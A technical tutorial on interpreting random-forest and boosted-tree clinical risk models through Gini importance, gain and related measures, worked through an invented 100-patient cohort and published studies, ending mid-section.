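# Gini importance and partial dependence plots for interpreting tree-ensemble models of clinical risk

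## Clinical risk models made of decision trees

A clinical risk model uses a patient's hospital records to estimate a probability, such as the chance that the patient will die within thirty days or that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Many of these models consist of decision trees, which are chains of simple questions that end in a prediction. A single tree is easy to read but often predicts poorly. Random forests and boosted trees usually predict much better, but they combine hundreds of trees, which is too many for anyone to read.

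Researchers commonly use two summaries to help interpret a tree-ensemble model of clinical risk. Gini importance ranks the inputs by how much they helped the trees separate patients who had the outcome from patients who did not. A partial dependence plot shows how the average predicted risk changes as one input varies. Both describe a model that has already been trained.

### What goes in and what comes out

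A clinical risk model estimates a patient's risk from predictors such as age, sex, blood pressure, medical history and laboratory results. Doctors already reason informally from such information. Louppe (2014), in *Understanding Random Forests*, gives the example of elderly heart-attack patients with low blood pressure, whom practitioners know from experience to be at high risk. A model calculates this kind of risk as a number, using data from past patients whose outcomes are on record.

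In an invented cohort of 100 patients, 20 died. The two yes/no predictors are whether the patient had low blood pressure and whether the patient was taking a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The model's predicted risk for a patient is the death rate in that patient's group.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure, no statin | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Low pressure, statin | 20 | 4 | 0.20 |
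| Normal pressure, no statin | 20 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Normal pressure, statin | 40 | 2 | 0.05 |

One way to judge the model is by whether it gives higher risks to the patients who died than to those who survived. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the share of pairs, each made up of one patient who died and one who survived, in which the patient who died had the higher predicted risk, with ties counting half. The 20 patients who died and the 80 who survived form 1,600 pairs. The model orders 1,004 of them correctly and 164 wrongly, and 432 are ties, so the AUC is 1,220/1,600, or 0.76. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ordering 1.

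The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, which is a serious limitation in medicine. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged. In the invented cohort, the AUC would stay at 0.76 while the model predicted 0.2 deaths instead of 20.

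Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, reveals that error. Among patients with a predicted risk of 0.20, about 20% should have the outcome. To make a calibration plot, analysts group patients by predicted risk and plot the observed share with the outcome in each group. Real models can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues examined ADNEX, which estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, in 894 women. Its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. A partial dependence plot has predicted risk on its vertical axis, so this kind of error changes the height of the curve.

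The invented model is perfectly calibrated only because its predictions are the death rates of the same patients it is compared with. Its predictions are also correct for every combination of predictor values, a standard that Van Calster and colleagues call practically unachievable in real use. Meeting it is easy with four combinations and 100 patients, but with a dozen predictors, most combinations have no patients. An ordinary calibration plot also cannot show whether the model predicts risk correctly for each combination.

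A model with good discrimination and calibration can still be unsafe to act on. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can harm patients through self-fulfilling prophecies while keeping good discrimination or calibration after deployment. If doctors withhold treatment because the model predicts death, the deaths that follow make the model look accurate.

### Growing one tree

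The algorithm that builds a decision tree starts with all the patients in one group and finds the split that best divides them. In the invented cohort, 20% of patients died. Splitting by blood pressure gives 40 patients with low pressure, of whom 35% died, and 60 with normal pressure, of whom 10% died. The algorithm scores each split by how much purer the new groups are than the group they came from, usually with Gini impurity, which is zero when all patients in a group have the same outcome and largest when half of them have it. For a predictor like age, it tries every cut point. It keeps the best split, then repeats the search within each new group until a stopping rule applies, such as a minimum number of patients. The final groups are called leaves. A new patient's predicted risk is the share of past patients in the same leaf who had the outcome.

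Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, grew a decision tree that a doctor could follow on paper. They used the records of 270 patients, 44% of whom had heart disease. From 13 predictors, the algorithm selected a thallium stress test, which images blood flow to the heart, for the first split. Only 22% of patients with a normal result had heart disease, against 74% of the others. The tree then split the others by the number of major vessels visible on fluoroscopy, a type of X-ray imaging, and predicted disease for those with one or more.

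Single trees are unstable, in that small changes in the data can rearrange them. In the invented cohort, an extreme case, splitting on the statin gives exactly the same result as splitting on blood pressure (14 deaths among 40 patients and 6 among 60), so the two splits score equally. If one of the deaths among low-pressure patients on a statin had instead occurred among low-pressure patients without one, the statin would be the better first split. Either order leads to the same four leaves here, but with more predictors and a limit on the tree's size, a different first split can lead to a quite different tree.

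A tree can also grow too large. If the algorithm keeps splitting until each leaf holds one patient, the tree reproduces its own data perfectly but has mostly captured chance patterns, a problem called overfitting. To limit this, Wright and colleagues grew a tree of 16 leaves and cut it back to six, the size with the lowest estimated error on patients outside the fitting data.

### Random forests

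Individual decision trees are unstable, so a random forest averages over many of them. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced this method, which makes the trees differ in two ways.

Each tree gets its own bootstrap sample of patients, drawn at random from the cohort with replacement until the sample is as large as the cohort. Some patients appear two or three times and others not at all. In a cohort of 100 patients, the chance that a given patient is never drawn is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

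At each split, the forest algorithm also draws a small random subset of the predictors and chooses only from those. The subset size is often the square root of the number of predictors, so three or four out of 13. The invented cohort has only two predictors, so each subset would contain one, and about half of the trees would start with blood pressure and half with the statin.

The second step looks perverse, since it often bars a tree from using the best available question. The reason for it is a formula for the variance of an average. If each tree's prediction has variance σ², and the predictions of any two trees have correlation ρ, then the average over B trees has variance

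ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B.

Adding trees shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first. When one predictor is very strong, nearly every tree splits on it first, so the trees resemble one another and ρ stays high. Excluding that predictor from some splits lowers ρ. It also allows weaker predictors to be used where the strong one would otherwise have been chosen, which directly affects any score of each predictor's contribution.

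Breiman's trees each vote for one outcome, but averaging the death rates in their leaves makes more sense for predicting risk. For example, a low-pressure patient on a statin falls in a leaf with a death rate near 20% in most trees. Nearly every tree votes for survival, so the share of votes for death is close to zero, while the average of the leaf rates is close to the correct 0.20. *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024) compared the two approaches over 200 repetitions and found that averaging was better calibrated and had a slightly higher AUC, although voting did not do badly there. The table uses round figures because they are easier to work with. A real forest fitted to the invented cohort would give risks close to the four in the table, but not exactly the same, because the death rates vary a little between bootstrap samples.

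A forest can be much more accurate than a single tree. On a diabetes dataset of 768 cases, Breiman found that individual trees misclassified 33.1% and the forest 24.2%. On a breast cancer dataset, the error rates were 6.3% and 2.9%. The comparison somewhat overstates the forest's advantage, because the individual trees were taken from the forest itself and were unpruned and made less accurate by the random draws. A carefully pruned tree would probably have come closer to the forest's accuracy.

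The patients left out of a tree's bootstrap sample are its out-of-bag patients, and they can be used to test the forest without a separate test set. Each patient's prediction comes only from the trees trained without that patient, about 180 in a forest of 500. A forest's performance on its own training data is a poor guide to its performance on new patients. *Identifying Predictors of Inpatient Verbal Aggression in a Forensic Psychiatric Setting* describes a forest of 15,000 trees with an AUC of 0.94 on the patients used to build it and 0.60 on out-of-bag patients, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. But a near-perfect training AUC does not necessarily mean that a forest is bad. In *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) found training AUCs close to 1 in forests that predicted ovarian malignancy and performed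 competitively on new patients. They attribute this to fully grown trees creating local peaks of probability around individual training cases, which barely affect how other patients are ranked. The peaks are more of a problem for the probabilities themselves, and Barreñada and colleagues argue against the usual advice to grow trees fully when the aim is to estimate a risk.

Out-of-bag error is far more trustworthy than the training score. However, Janitza and Hornung (2018), in *On the overestimation of random forest's out-of-bag error*, found that it can overstate the true error, particularly with few patients and many predictors. Breiman had thought out-of-bag error was as accurate as the error on a separate test set the same size as the training set.

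### Boosted trees

Boosting also adds up many trees, but it grows them in sequence, each to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001) describes a version called gradient boosting. Its simplest form, which minimises squared errors, is easy to follow on the invented cohort.

In this example, the model first predicts 0.20 for every patient, so the error is +0.80 for each patient who died and −0.20 for each survivor. A tree with a single split is then fitted to these errors, and it splits on blood pressure. The average error is +0.15 in the low-pressure group and −0.10 in the normal group, so the predictions become 0.35 and 0.10. Within the low-pressure group, the prediction is now too low for patients without a statin and too high for patients with one. A second small tree therefore splits on statin use. After its correction, the four predictions,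 in the order of the table, are 0.475, 0.267, 0.225 and 0.017, which are fairly close to the actual risks of 0.50, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.05.

Adding more one-question trees cannot close the gap completely, because their sum has to add the same amount for low pressure whether or not the patient takes a statin. In the cohort, low pressure adds 0.30 without the drug and 0.15 with it. A tree with two questions in a row can represent this difference. The size of the individual trees therefore limits how much one predictor's effect can depend on another.

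In practice, for yes/no outcomes, the trees add up to the logarithm of the odds, which a formula converts into a probability between zero and one. The algorithm also applies only a fraction of each correction, often a tenth, so it needs more trees. XGBoost, a popular implementation, penalizes complexity and can restrict each tree to a random subset of predictors, much as a forest does at each split.

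Boosting, which builds each new tree to correct earlier errors, can become less accurate when outcomes are recorded wrongly. Breiman randomly altered 5% of the outcomes in several datasets. On the breast cancer data, this raised the error rate of AdaBoost, an older boosting method that gives more weight to misclassified cases, by 43%, compared with 1.8% for a random forest. Gradient boosting works differently and may be less affected, but miscoded outcomes are common enough in hospital data to make this a concern.

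### Too many trees to read

If a forest has 500 trees and a patient passes through eight questions in each, the patient's predicted risk depends on 4,000 answers. The same predictor appears near the top of some trees and near the bottom of others, with different cut points and after different earlier questions. Examining one tree as a typical example does not help, because removing any single tree from this forest changes a predicted risk by at most 0.002. In a boosted model, the 300th tree corrects errors left by the first 299, so it cannot be understood without knowing those errors. Breiman called a forest "impenetrable" to simple interpretation, and no later change to the method has made forests easier to interpret.

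Doctors have good reason to want an explanation along with a predicted risk. Louppe argues that interpretability often matters as much as accuracy to practitioners, because it is hard to trust a result that seems to come from nowhere. Friedman's approach is to identify the predictors that most influence the model, then examine how the prediction depends on them. Gini importance measures influence but has no sign, so a predictor that sharply lowers the risk can have the same score as one that sharply raises it. Partial dependence shows the direction, averaged over patients.

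Gini importance and partial dependence have separate origins. In their 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees*, Breiman, Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone proposed an importance measure for single trees that credits each predictor with the improvement from the splits made on it. Friedman averaged that measure over boosted trees in his 2001 paper, which also introduced partial dependence. Breiman's paper on forests, from the same year, is sometimes wrongly cited as the source of Gini importance. It used permutation importance, which shuffles a predictor's values among the out-of-bag patients and measures how much accuracy falls.

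Explaining a model is also different from explaining a disease. Wright and colleagues state that methods built for prediction do not by themselves help to understand diseases or identify risk factors. Friedman wrote that his tools can inform us about the real relationship between inputs and outcome only to the extent that the model reflects it. Even a model that reflects the data perfectly may not answer the medical question. In the invented cohort, the predicted risk for a low-pressure patient is 0.50 without a statin and 0.20 with one. The drug may have saved lives, or doctors may have avoided prescribing it to patients who were already dying and whom it would not have helped. The 100 records, and every importance score and curve computed from them, would be the same in either case.

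## How Gini importance is computed in a random forest

A predictor's Gini importance is the total decrease in Gini impurity from all the splits made on it, with each decrease weighted by the share of patients who reach that split and the total averaged over the trees. This takes almost no extra calculation, because the algorithm already computed the decreases when choosing the splits.

### The fall in impurity at one split

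If a share p of a group of patients had the outcome, the group's Gini impurity is

G = 2p(1 − p).

Gini impurity, G, is the chance that two patients drawn at random from the group, with replacement, had different outcomes. Its maximum is 0.5. In the invented cohort, where 20% died, G = 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

Each group of patients in a tree is a node. When a split divides a node of n patients into a left node of n_L patients and a right node of n_R, the fall in impurity is

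Δ = G − (n_L/n) G_L − (n_R/n) G_R.

After the split on blood pressure, the impurity is 0.455 in the low-pressure group (40 patients, 35% died) and 0.180 in the normal-pressure group (60 patients, 10% died). The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.455 + 0.6 × 0.180 = 0.290, so the split lowers impurity by 0.030. A first split on the statin also lowers impurity by 0.030.

The low-pressure group is less pure than the whole cohort because its death rate is closer to one half. A split only has to improve the average purity of the two new nodes. For the patients used to grow the tree, that average never gets worse, and it stays the same only if both new nodes have the same death rate.

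### From splits to a score

After splitting on blood pressure, the tree splits both new nodes on the statin. Among low-pressure patients, this lowers the impurity by 0.045, more than the first split did. But this node contains only 40 of the 100 patients, so the algorithm multiplies the decrease by 0.4 before adding it to the statin's importance.

| Node | Patients | Split on | Impurity before | Impurity after | Fall | Weighted fall |
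|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cohort | 100 | Blood pressure | 0.320 | 0.290 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Low pressure | 40 | Statin | 0.455 | 0.410 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| Normal pressure | 60 | Statin | 0.180 | 0.170 | 0.010 | 0.006 |

In this tree, blood pressure scores 0.030 and the statin scores 0.018 + 0.006 = 0.024. In a tree that splits on the statin first, the two scores are swapped.

For a forest of B trees grown on n patients each, the importance of a predictor X is

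Imp(X) = (1/B) Σ_trees Σ_nodes (n_t/n) Δ_t,

where the inner sum covers the nodes that the tree splits on X, n_t is the number of patients in such a node, and Δ_t is the fall in impurity there. With one predictor drawn at random for each split, about half the trees start with each, so both score (0.030 + 0.024)/2 = 0.027.

At the second level, the algorithm may draw blood pressure again for a group in which everyone has low pressure, so it cannot split that group on blood pressure. According to the scikit-learn documentation for *sklearn.ensemble.RandomForestClassifier*, the search then continues to other predictors until it finds a valid split, so every tree in this example uses both predictors. With bootstrap samples, the scores would on average be slightly higher than 0.027, because chance variation tends to widen the differences between groups.

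### Why the score has no sign

Low blood pressure is damaging in this model and the statin is protective, yet both score 0.027. The reason is easier to see if the fall at a split is rewritten as

Δ = 2 w_L w_R (r_L − r_R)²,

where w_L and w_R are the shares of the node's patients who go left and right, and r_L and r_R are the death rates on the two sides. For the first split on blood pressure, this gives 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.35 − 0.10)² = 0.030. Squaring the difference in death rates removes its sign, so the score is the same whichever side has more deaths.

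The same formula shows that the score depends on how common a predictor is as well as how strong its effect is. The product w_L w_R is largest when a split divides the patients in half and very small when nearly all of them fall on one side. Suppose two of the 100 patients had a rare condition and both died. The death rate would be 100% with the condition and 18% without it, but the split would lower impurity by only 0.026, less than the split on blood pressure. A doctor would care a great deal about the condition if a patient had it, but the split would add little to Gini importance, which measures how much a predictor helps to sort the whole cohort.

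### The link to explained variation

When an outcome is coded as 1 for death and 0 for survival, its variance is p(1 − p) and its Gini impurity is exactly twice that. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, derive this from the more general result that Gini impurity equals the sum of the variances of the yes/no indicators for each category, however many categories there are. Death and survival each contribute p(1 − p). Scoring splits by variance would therefore halve every importance and leave the ranking unchanged.

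The total of a tree's scores is the sum of its weighted falls in impurity, which equals the impurity of the whole cohort minus the average impurity of the leaves. The impurity of every intermediate node cancels, because the split that creates the node subtracts it and the split that divides the node adds it back. In the example, the total is 0.320 − 0.266 = 0.054, which matches 0.030 + 0.024. Dividing by 0.320 gives 17%, the share of the variation in the outcome that the tree explains, usually written R².

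Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, states the same identity in terms of variance. The variance of the outcome equals the sum of the importances plus the tree's mean squared error on its training data. For the invented cohort, this is 0.160 = 0.027 + 0.133. The 0.027 is half the total of 0.054, and matches each predictor's score only because the two scores are equal. The model's R² is only 17%, even though it is perfectly calibrated on these patients and has an AUC of 0.76, because each patient either dies or survives and even a correct risk of 0.20 leaves most of that variation unexplained.

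The identity also applies to each predictor separately. In *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2025) treat a tree as a linear regression in which each split is an input. A predictor's importance is the regression's R² on the training data when the coefficients for splits on all other predictors are set to zero. In the tree that starts with blood pressure, blood pressure explains 9.4% of the variation and the statin 7.5%, which add up to the same 17%.

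Li and colleagues express the score as twice the covariance between a predictor's contributions to the predictions and the actual outcomes. In the same tree, the statin split changes the prediction for a low-pressure patient on a statin from 0.35 to 0.20, a contribution of −0.15. For a low-pressure patient without a statin, the contribution is +0.15. For patients with normal pressure, it is −0.05 on a statin and +0.10 without one. The covariance between these contributions and the outcomes is 0.012, so the statin's Gini score is 0.024. The contributions for individual patients are signed, but the covariance is positive for any predictor that helps the tree, because patients whose predictions it raised died more often than patients whose predictions it lowered.

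When read as explained variation, a forest's total is the average R² of the individual trees, each measured on its own bootstrap sample, rather than the R² of the forest's combined prediction. It also measures fit to the training data. If the invented cohort's records included each patient's exact time of admission, a tree could keep splitting until every leaf was pure. The scores would then add up to the full 0.320, even if time of admission were unrelated to death. Most of that total would come from fitting chance patterns, which is one reason Gini importance favours predictors with many distinct values.

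Scornet concludes that importance should never be calculated from fully grown trees, but scikit-learn grows trees fully by default. Anyone who wants the scores to reflect real explained variation therefore has to limit tree growth, for example by requiring a minimum number of patients in each leaf.

### What the theorems cover

For decades, researchers used Gini importance without knowing what it estimated. The strongest results so far apply to simplified forests or simplified data.

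*Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees* (Louppe et al., 2013) analyzes forests of "totally randomized" trees. At each node, the algorithm picks a predictor at random from those not yet used on that branch, without checking whether it is useful, and makes one branch for each of its values. It continues until every branch has used every predictor. With unlimited data and trees, a predictor's importance is the average amount by which it lowers impurity, taken over every position it could have in the tree and every set of predictors that could come before it. In the invented cohort, blood pressure lowers impurity by 0.030 when it comes first and by 0.024 when it comes after the statin, so its importance is the average of the two, 0.027.

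Louppe and colleagues used this formula to prove that a predictor scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant, meaning it gives no information about the outcome either alone or in combination with other predictors. They also proved that adding irrelevant predictors does not change the scores of the others. They worked mainly with entropy, another measure of impurity, and showed that these results also hold for Gini impurity.

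Neither guarantee holds for an ordinary random forest, because the algorithm compares several candidate predictors at each split and keeps the best. A strong predictor can therefore be chosen every time over a similar but slightly weaker one, leaving the weaker one with a score of zero even though it is relevant. In a later thesis, Louppe describes two further problems with standard forests and traces them to errors in estimating impurity from limited data and to the use of two-way splits.

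Louppe and colleagues showed how much the number of candidates matters by training trees to identify the digits 0 to 9 from the seven lights of a digital display. With one random candidate at each split, the lower-left light scored 0.658 and the lower-right light 0.221, a ratio of about three to one. When the algorithm could choose among all seven lights, the scores were 0.835 and 0.120, a ratio of about seven to one. The scores of all seven lights added up to 3.321 in both cases. The trees explained the same data equally well, but the tuning setting substantially changed each light's share of the total.

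Scornet's theorem applies to trees that choose the best split, as ordinary forests do. It requires the predictors to be independent and their effects to add up without interactions. With unlimited data and trees of limited depth, each predictor's score then approaches the variance of its own contribution to the outcome. Suppose two independent blood tests, both spread evenly between 0 and 1, affect the length of a hospital stay with coefficients of 1 and −2. Their scores approach 1/12 and 4/12. The second test has twice the effect of the first but four times the importance, and the sign of its coefficient doesn't affect its score.

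Scornet proved this for regression, where the outcome is a quantity such as length of stay. He notes that extending the proof to yes/no outcomes is not straightforward, because it relies on an additive model that has no equivalent in classification. The theorem therefore does not directly cover the clinical risk models considered here, but it is a useful guide because Gini impurity is linked to variance. The theorem also does not establish how many patients are needed for a reliable ranking.

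Scornet calls importance "intrinsically ill-defined" when predictors interact or depend on one another. The invented cohort has both problems, since the effect of low blood pressure depends on whether the patient takes a statin, and patients with low blood pressure were less likely to be taking one. As a result, blood pressure scores 0.030 in one tree and 0.024 in the other, although the two trees make identical predictions and both scores are correct. Averaging over many trees gives a stable score of 0.027, but this depends on how often the algorithm puts each predictor first.

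Scornet found that in a model where the predictors are multiplied together, the predictor used for the second split gets a larger importance score than the one used for the first. Judging importance by which predictors appear near the top of the trees can therefore be misleading.

### The scales that software reports

Programs report the same calculation on very different scales. Scikit-learn divides the scores by their total, so they add up to 1. In the invented cohort, blood pressure and the statin would each score 0.5.

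The R package randomForest does not divide Gini importance by the number of patients. R Documentation's *Extract variable importance measure* defines the score as the total decrease in node impurities from splitting on a predictor, averaged over all trees. In the package's source code, which Liaw and Wiener (2002) based on Breiman and Adele Cutler's original program, the final step divides each total only by the number of trees. Each fall in impurity therefore counts in proportion to the number of patients in the node. The two predictors would each score about 2.7 with 100 patients, and about 27 with 1,000 patients and the same death rates.

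This difference has confused users since at least 2013, when one wrote to the scikit-learn mailing list that he was astonished by how large R's values were. In R, a score of 27 from one hospital's forest and 2.7 from another's may mean only that the first hospital had ten times as many patients.

Shares avoid that problem but don't show how much the trees explained. They add up to 1 whether the trees explain 80% of the variation or 5%. Shares also shrink as predictors are added, because the same total is divided among more of them. A useful reference point is the equal share, 1 divided by the number of predictors, but scoring above it does not amount to passing a statistical test.

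### Reading the scores of a real model

*Development and Internal Validation of an Interpretable Machine Learning Model for Identifying* past-year self-injury (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 410 adolescents with depression at four hospitals in Zhejiang, China, 274 of whom had deliberately injured themselves in the past year without intending to die. The researchers used scikit-learn to grow a forest of 1,500 trees on 287 of the adolescents and kept the other 123 for testing. The model had 67 predictors, including psychiatric history and dozens of blood tests. Some predictors were categories coded as several yes/no inputs, which brought the number of inputs to 88. For each of these predictors, the researchers added together the importance scores of its inputs.

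With 67 predictors, an equal share is 1/67, or about 0.015. The five highest scores were:

| Predictor | Gini importance | Multiple of an equal share |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | 0.157 | 10.5 |
| Sex | 0.096 | 6.4 |
| Creatinine | 0.032 | 2.1 |
| Total triiodothyronine (T3) | 0.030 | 2.0 |
| Thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) | 0.028 | 1.9 |

Suicidal ideation, meaning that the patient had seriously considered suicide in the past month, stands out with 15.7% of the total fall in impurity. This does not mean that it explains 15.7% of the variation in self-injury. Creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, has only about twice the share it would have if all predictors were equally important. The other 62 predictors together hold about 66% of the importance, but none of them scores higher than thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH).

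Two of the model's settings affect these numbers. Liu and colleagues weighted the patients so that those with and without self-injury counted equally, although two thirds of the sample had self-injured. The impurity at the top of each tree was therefore about 0.50 instead of 0.44, and the scores apply to a rebalanced group of patients. The algorithm also considered 44 of the 88 inputs at each split, whereas the usual square-root rule would give about nine. As with the digital display, allowing more candidates probably increased the strongest predictor's share of the importance.

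Each leaf had to contain at least 12 patients, so the trees were not fully grown, but the importance scores are still a poor guide to which predictors helped the model identify self-injury in new patients. The forest with all 67 predictors had an AUC of 0.681 on the test patients. When Liu and colleagues removed suicidal ideation and previous suicide attempts and refitted the forest, the AUC fell to 0.540, close to guessing, even though the remaining 65 predictors had accounted for more than 80% of the Gini importance in the full model. A simple logistic regression using suicidal ideation alone had an AUC of 0.701, slightly higher than that of the full forest.

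T3's rank of fourth is especially doubtful, because its median was 1.83 nmol/L both in patients who had self-injured and in those who had not. Previous suicide attempt ranked only tenth, although 32% of the patients who had self-injured had attempted suicide, compared with 15% of the others. T3 could matter in combination with other predictors, but shuffling its values among the test patients raised the AUC by 0.011, whereas shuffling suicidal ideation lowered it by 0.134.

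The result for sex is harder to interpret. Sex ranked second, and 73% of the girls had self-injured compared with 47% of the boys, so the trees could split on a difference between the sexes. But shuffling sex among the test patients made almost no difference to the AUC, and a forest fitted without it had a slightly higher AUC of 0.692. The test group included only 26 boys, too few to conclude that sex was useless.

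## How importance is computed in boosted trees

A predictor's importance in a boosted model is computed as in a forest, by adding up how much its splits improved the fit. Researchers sometimes call this "Gini importance", but the name is usually wrong for a boosted model. A forest's trees predict the outcome itself, so each node has a share of patients who died and therefore a Gini impurity. Gradient boosting fits its trees to the errors left by earlier trees, and Gini impurity can't be calculated from those errors because they are numbers rather than categories.

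### From Gini impurity to squared error

At the first boosting step on the invented cohort, the two calculations still agree, apart from a factor of two. With a starting prediction of 0.20 for everyone, the squared errors add up to 16. A split on blood pressure reduces this total to 14.5. The improvement of 1.5, or 0.015 per patient, is half the 0.030 decrease in Gini impurity for the same split.

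After that step, the errors are +0.65 and −0.35 in the low-pressure group and +0.90 and −0.10 in the normal-pressure group. The formula 2p(1 − p) can't be applied to these errors because there is no longer a share p, but the next tree can still reduce the squared error.

This also applies when the model predicts a yes/no outcome. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.ensemble.GradientBoostingClassifier*, the program fits regression trees to the negative gradient of the loss. With log loss, the usual loss for probabilities, the negative gradient is the outcome minus the predicted risk. The naming has confused users. In *impurity criterion in gradient boosted regression trees*, Lyashevska (2017) described building similar boosted models in R and scikit-learn, getting rather different importance plots, and wondering whether scikit-learn's measure was a Gini index.

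AdaBoost is an exception because it keeps the yes/no outcomes and reweights the patients after each tree, so its trees can use Gini splits. Suppose the first tree splits the invented cohort on blood pressure. Most patients in both groups survived, so the tree predicts survival for everyone and misclassifies all 20 deaths. AdaBoost then reweights the cohort so that those 20 patients carry half the total weight. Splitting on blood pressure again would lower the weighted impurity by 0.070, compared with 0.030 the first time. The score is still a Gini importance, but it is computed on a weighted cohort in which death is much more common than it was in the hospital.

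### Friedman's relative influence

Friedman scored each split by its improvement in squared error,

î² = (n_L n_R / (n_L + n_R)) (m_L − m_R)²,

where n_L and n_R are the numbers of patients on the two sides and m_L and m_R are their average errors. For the first split on blood pressure, this is 24 × 0.25² = 1.5. The relative influence of predictor j in a model of M trees is

I_j = √[(1/M) Σ_trees Σ_nodes î²],

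where the inner sum covers the nodes that split on j. Friedman then rescaled the scores so that the largest is 100.

In the two-tree model described earlier, the first tree splits on blood pressure and reduces the squared error by 1.5, and the second splits on the statin and reduces it by 1.04. Averaging over the two trees and taking square roots gives 0.87 and 0.72, or 100 and 83 after rescaling. Blood pressure scores higher only because the model split on it first, since the two predictors are interchangeable in this cohort. Applying a tenth of each tree's correction would nearly remove the gap, because the statin's first split would then reduce the squared error by 1.45.

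The 1984 book by Breiman and colleagues added a procedure for finding influential predictors hidden behind similar ones. Friedman considered it less essential in boosting, where each predictor gets many more chances to be used. He relied partly on the large number of splits to even out chance choices between similar predictors.

The square root comes from the quantity Friedman wanted to approximate, which combines how steeply the prediction changes as a predictor changes and how much that predictor varies. A tree's predictions move in jumps, so they have no slope in the strict sense, and Friedman used the sum of squared-error improvements as a substitute. He wrote that the motivation for this was "based purely on heuristic arguments".

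As a partial justification, he tested it on simulated data with ten uncorrelated predictors of equal variance. The outcome was a weighted sum of the predictors plus noise as large as the signal. The weights had sizes from 1 to 10 and alternating signs, so half of the predictors raised the outcome and half lowered it. The ranking was correct in all ten trials. The average scores were also close to proportional to the sizes of the weights: the predictor with weight 10 scored 100, the one with weight −5 scored 51.7, and the one with weight −1 scored 13.0. The test was easy because it had no correlated predictors or interactions. The scores also did not show which predictors lowered the outcome.

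Leaving out the square root makes the top predictor look more dominant in the same model. On the squared scale, the scores of 51.7 and 13.0 would become about 27 and 2. Scikit-learn's importance function takes no square root, so its scores are not directly comparable with Friedman's.

The scores also depend on the loss that the model minimizes. Friedman described a version of boosting that minimizes absolute errors, which can be used to predict a quantity such as length of stay. This version fits each tree only to the signs of the errors, so a patient who stayed 40 days longer than predicted counts the same as one who stayed a day longer. A predictor that identifies a few extremely long stays could therefore score much lower than it would with squared errors.

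### The gain formula in XGBoost

Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, score splits by an approximate improvement in the loss itself. The approximation uses the loss's first and second derivatives for each patient. With log loss, these are p − y and p(1 − p), where p is the patient's current predicted risk and y is 1 for death and 0 for survival. If G and H are the sums of the two derivatives over the patients in a node, and the subscripts L and R mark the new nodes, the split gain is

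Gain = ½ [G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ)] − γ.

The setting λ controls the penalty on large corrections, and γ is a fixed penalty for each added leaf. Chen and Guestrin compare the underlying score to an impurity measure that works for a wider range of losses.

At the first step on the invented cohort, every patient has p = 0.20, so each contributes 0.16 to H. The split on blood pressure gives:

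| Group | Patients | Deaths | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 40 | 14 | −6 | 6.4 |
| Normal pressure | 60 | 6 | +6 | 9.6 |
| Whole cohort | 100 | 20 | 0 | 16 |

With λ and γ set to zero, the gain is ½(36/6.4 + 36/9.6) = 4.69. This approximation is close to 4.64, the amount the log loss would fall if the actual death rates of the two groups replaced 0.20.

The gain of 4.69 is the squared-error improvement of 1.5 divided by 2 × 0.16. The two measures therefore rank splits identically as long as all patients have the same predicted risk. They can disagree in later trees, because a patient with a predicted risk of 0.50 adds 0.25 to H and one with a risk of 0.05 adds only 0.0475.

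Regularization can change the ranking even at the first step. The rare condition in the earlier example affected two patients, both of whom died. Without regularization, a split on it has a gain of 4.08, not far below blood pressure's 4.69. Setting λ to 1 reduces blood pressure's gain only to 4.13 but cuts the rare condition's to 1.05, because λ is large compared with the H of two patients. This makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in tiny groups, but a low gain may partly reflect the choice of λ.

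The absolute size of a gain means little outside the program and dataset that produced it. For example, Chen and Guestrin's formula includes a factor of ½, but their pseudocode for finding splits omits it and would give 9.375 instead of 4.69. Converting the scores to shares removes constant factors like this.

### A share of gain is not a share of explained variation

In a forest, the Gini scores add up to the variation that the trees explain in their own training data. Boosted trees generally lack this property, because the algorithm scores each split by the gain from the full correction but then applies only a fraction of that correction.

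If that fraction is a tenth, the first split on blood pressure still scores 1.5, but the squared error falls by only 0.285. This is 19% of the score, because nine tenths of each group's average error remains and 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Later trees fit the remaining error, and their splits are scored for reducing it again. With squared-error boosting at this setting, the scores add up to about five times the actual reduction in error.

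*Spatial analysis of under-five children mortality and associated determinants in Ghana* (Iddrisu, Adzesi and Siddiq, 2026) provides an example of how a share of gain can be misread. The study fitted a gradient boosting model to death rates in Ghana's 16 regions, so each row of data was a region, not a patient. Antenatal care coverage received about 76% of the total gain, and caesarean rates about 10%. The abstract reports that antenatal care explained "over 75%" of the variation in mortality, but a predictor could have 76% of the gain in a model that explained almost none of it.

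Their main analysis, a Bayesian spatial model, gave much weaker support for an association with antenatal care. The estimated relative risk was 0.99 for each one-unit increase in coverage (95% credible interval 0.97 to 1.01), which is compatible with no association. The headline percentage came from the boosted model, which Iddrisu and colleagues describe as exploratory and possibly overfitted because there were so few regions.

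### Gain, split count and coverage

Programs also offer two simpler measures. Split count is the number of times the trees split on a predictor. Coverage is based on how many patients reach those splits. The three measures can rank the same predictors differently, even in one small tree.

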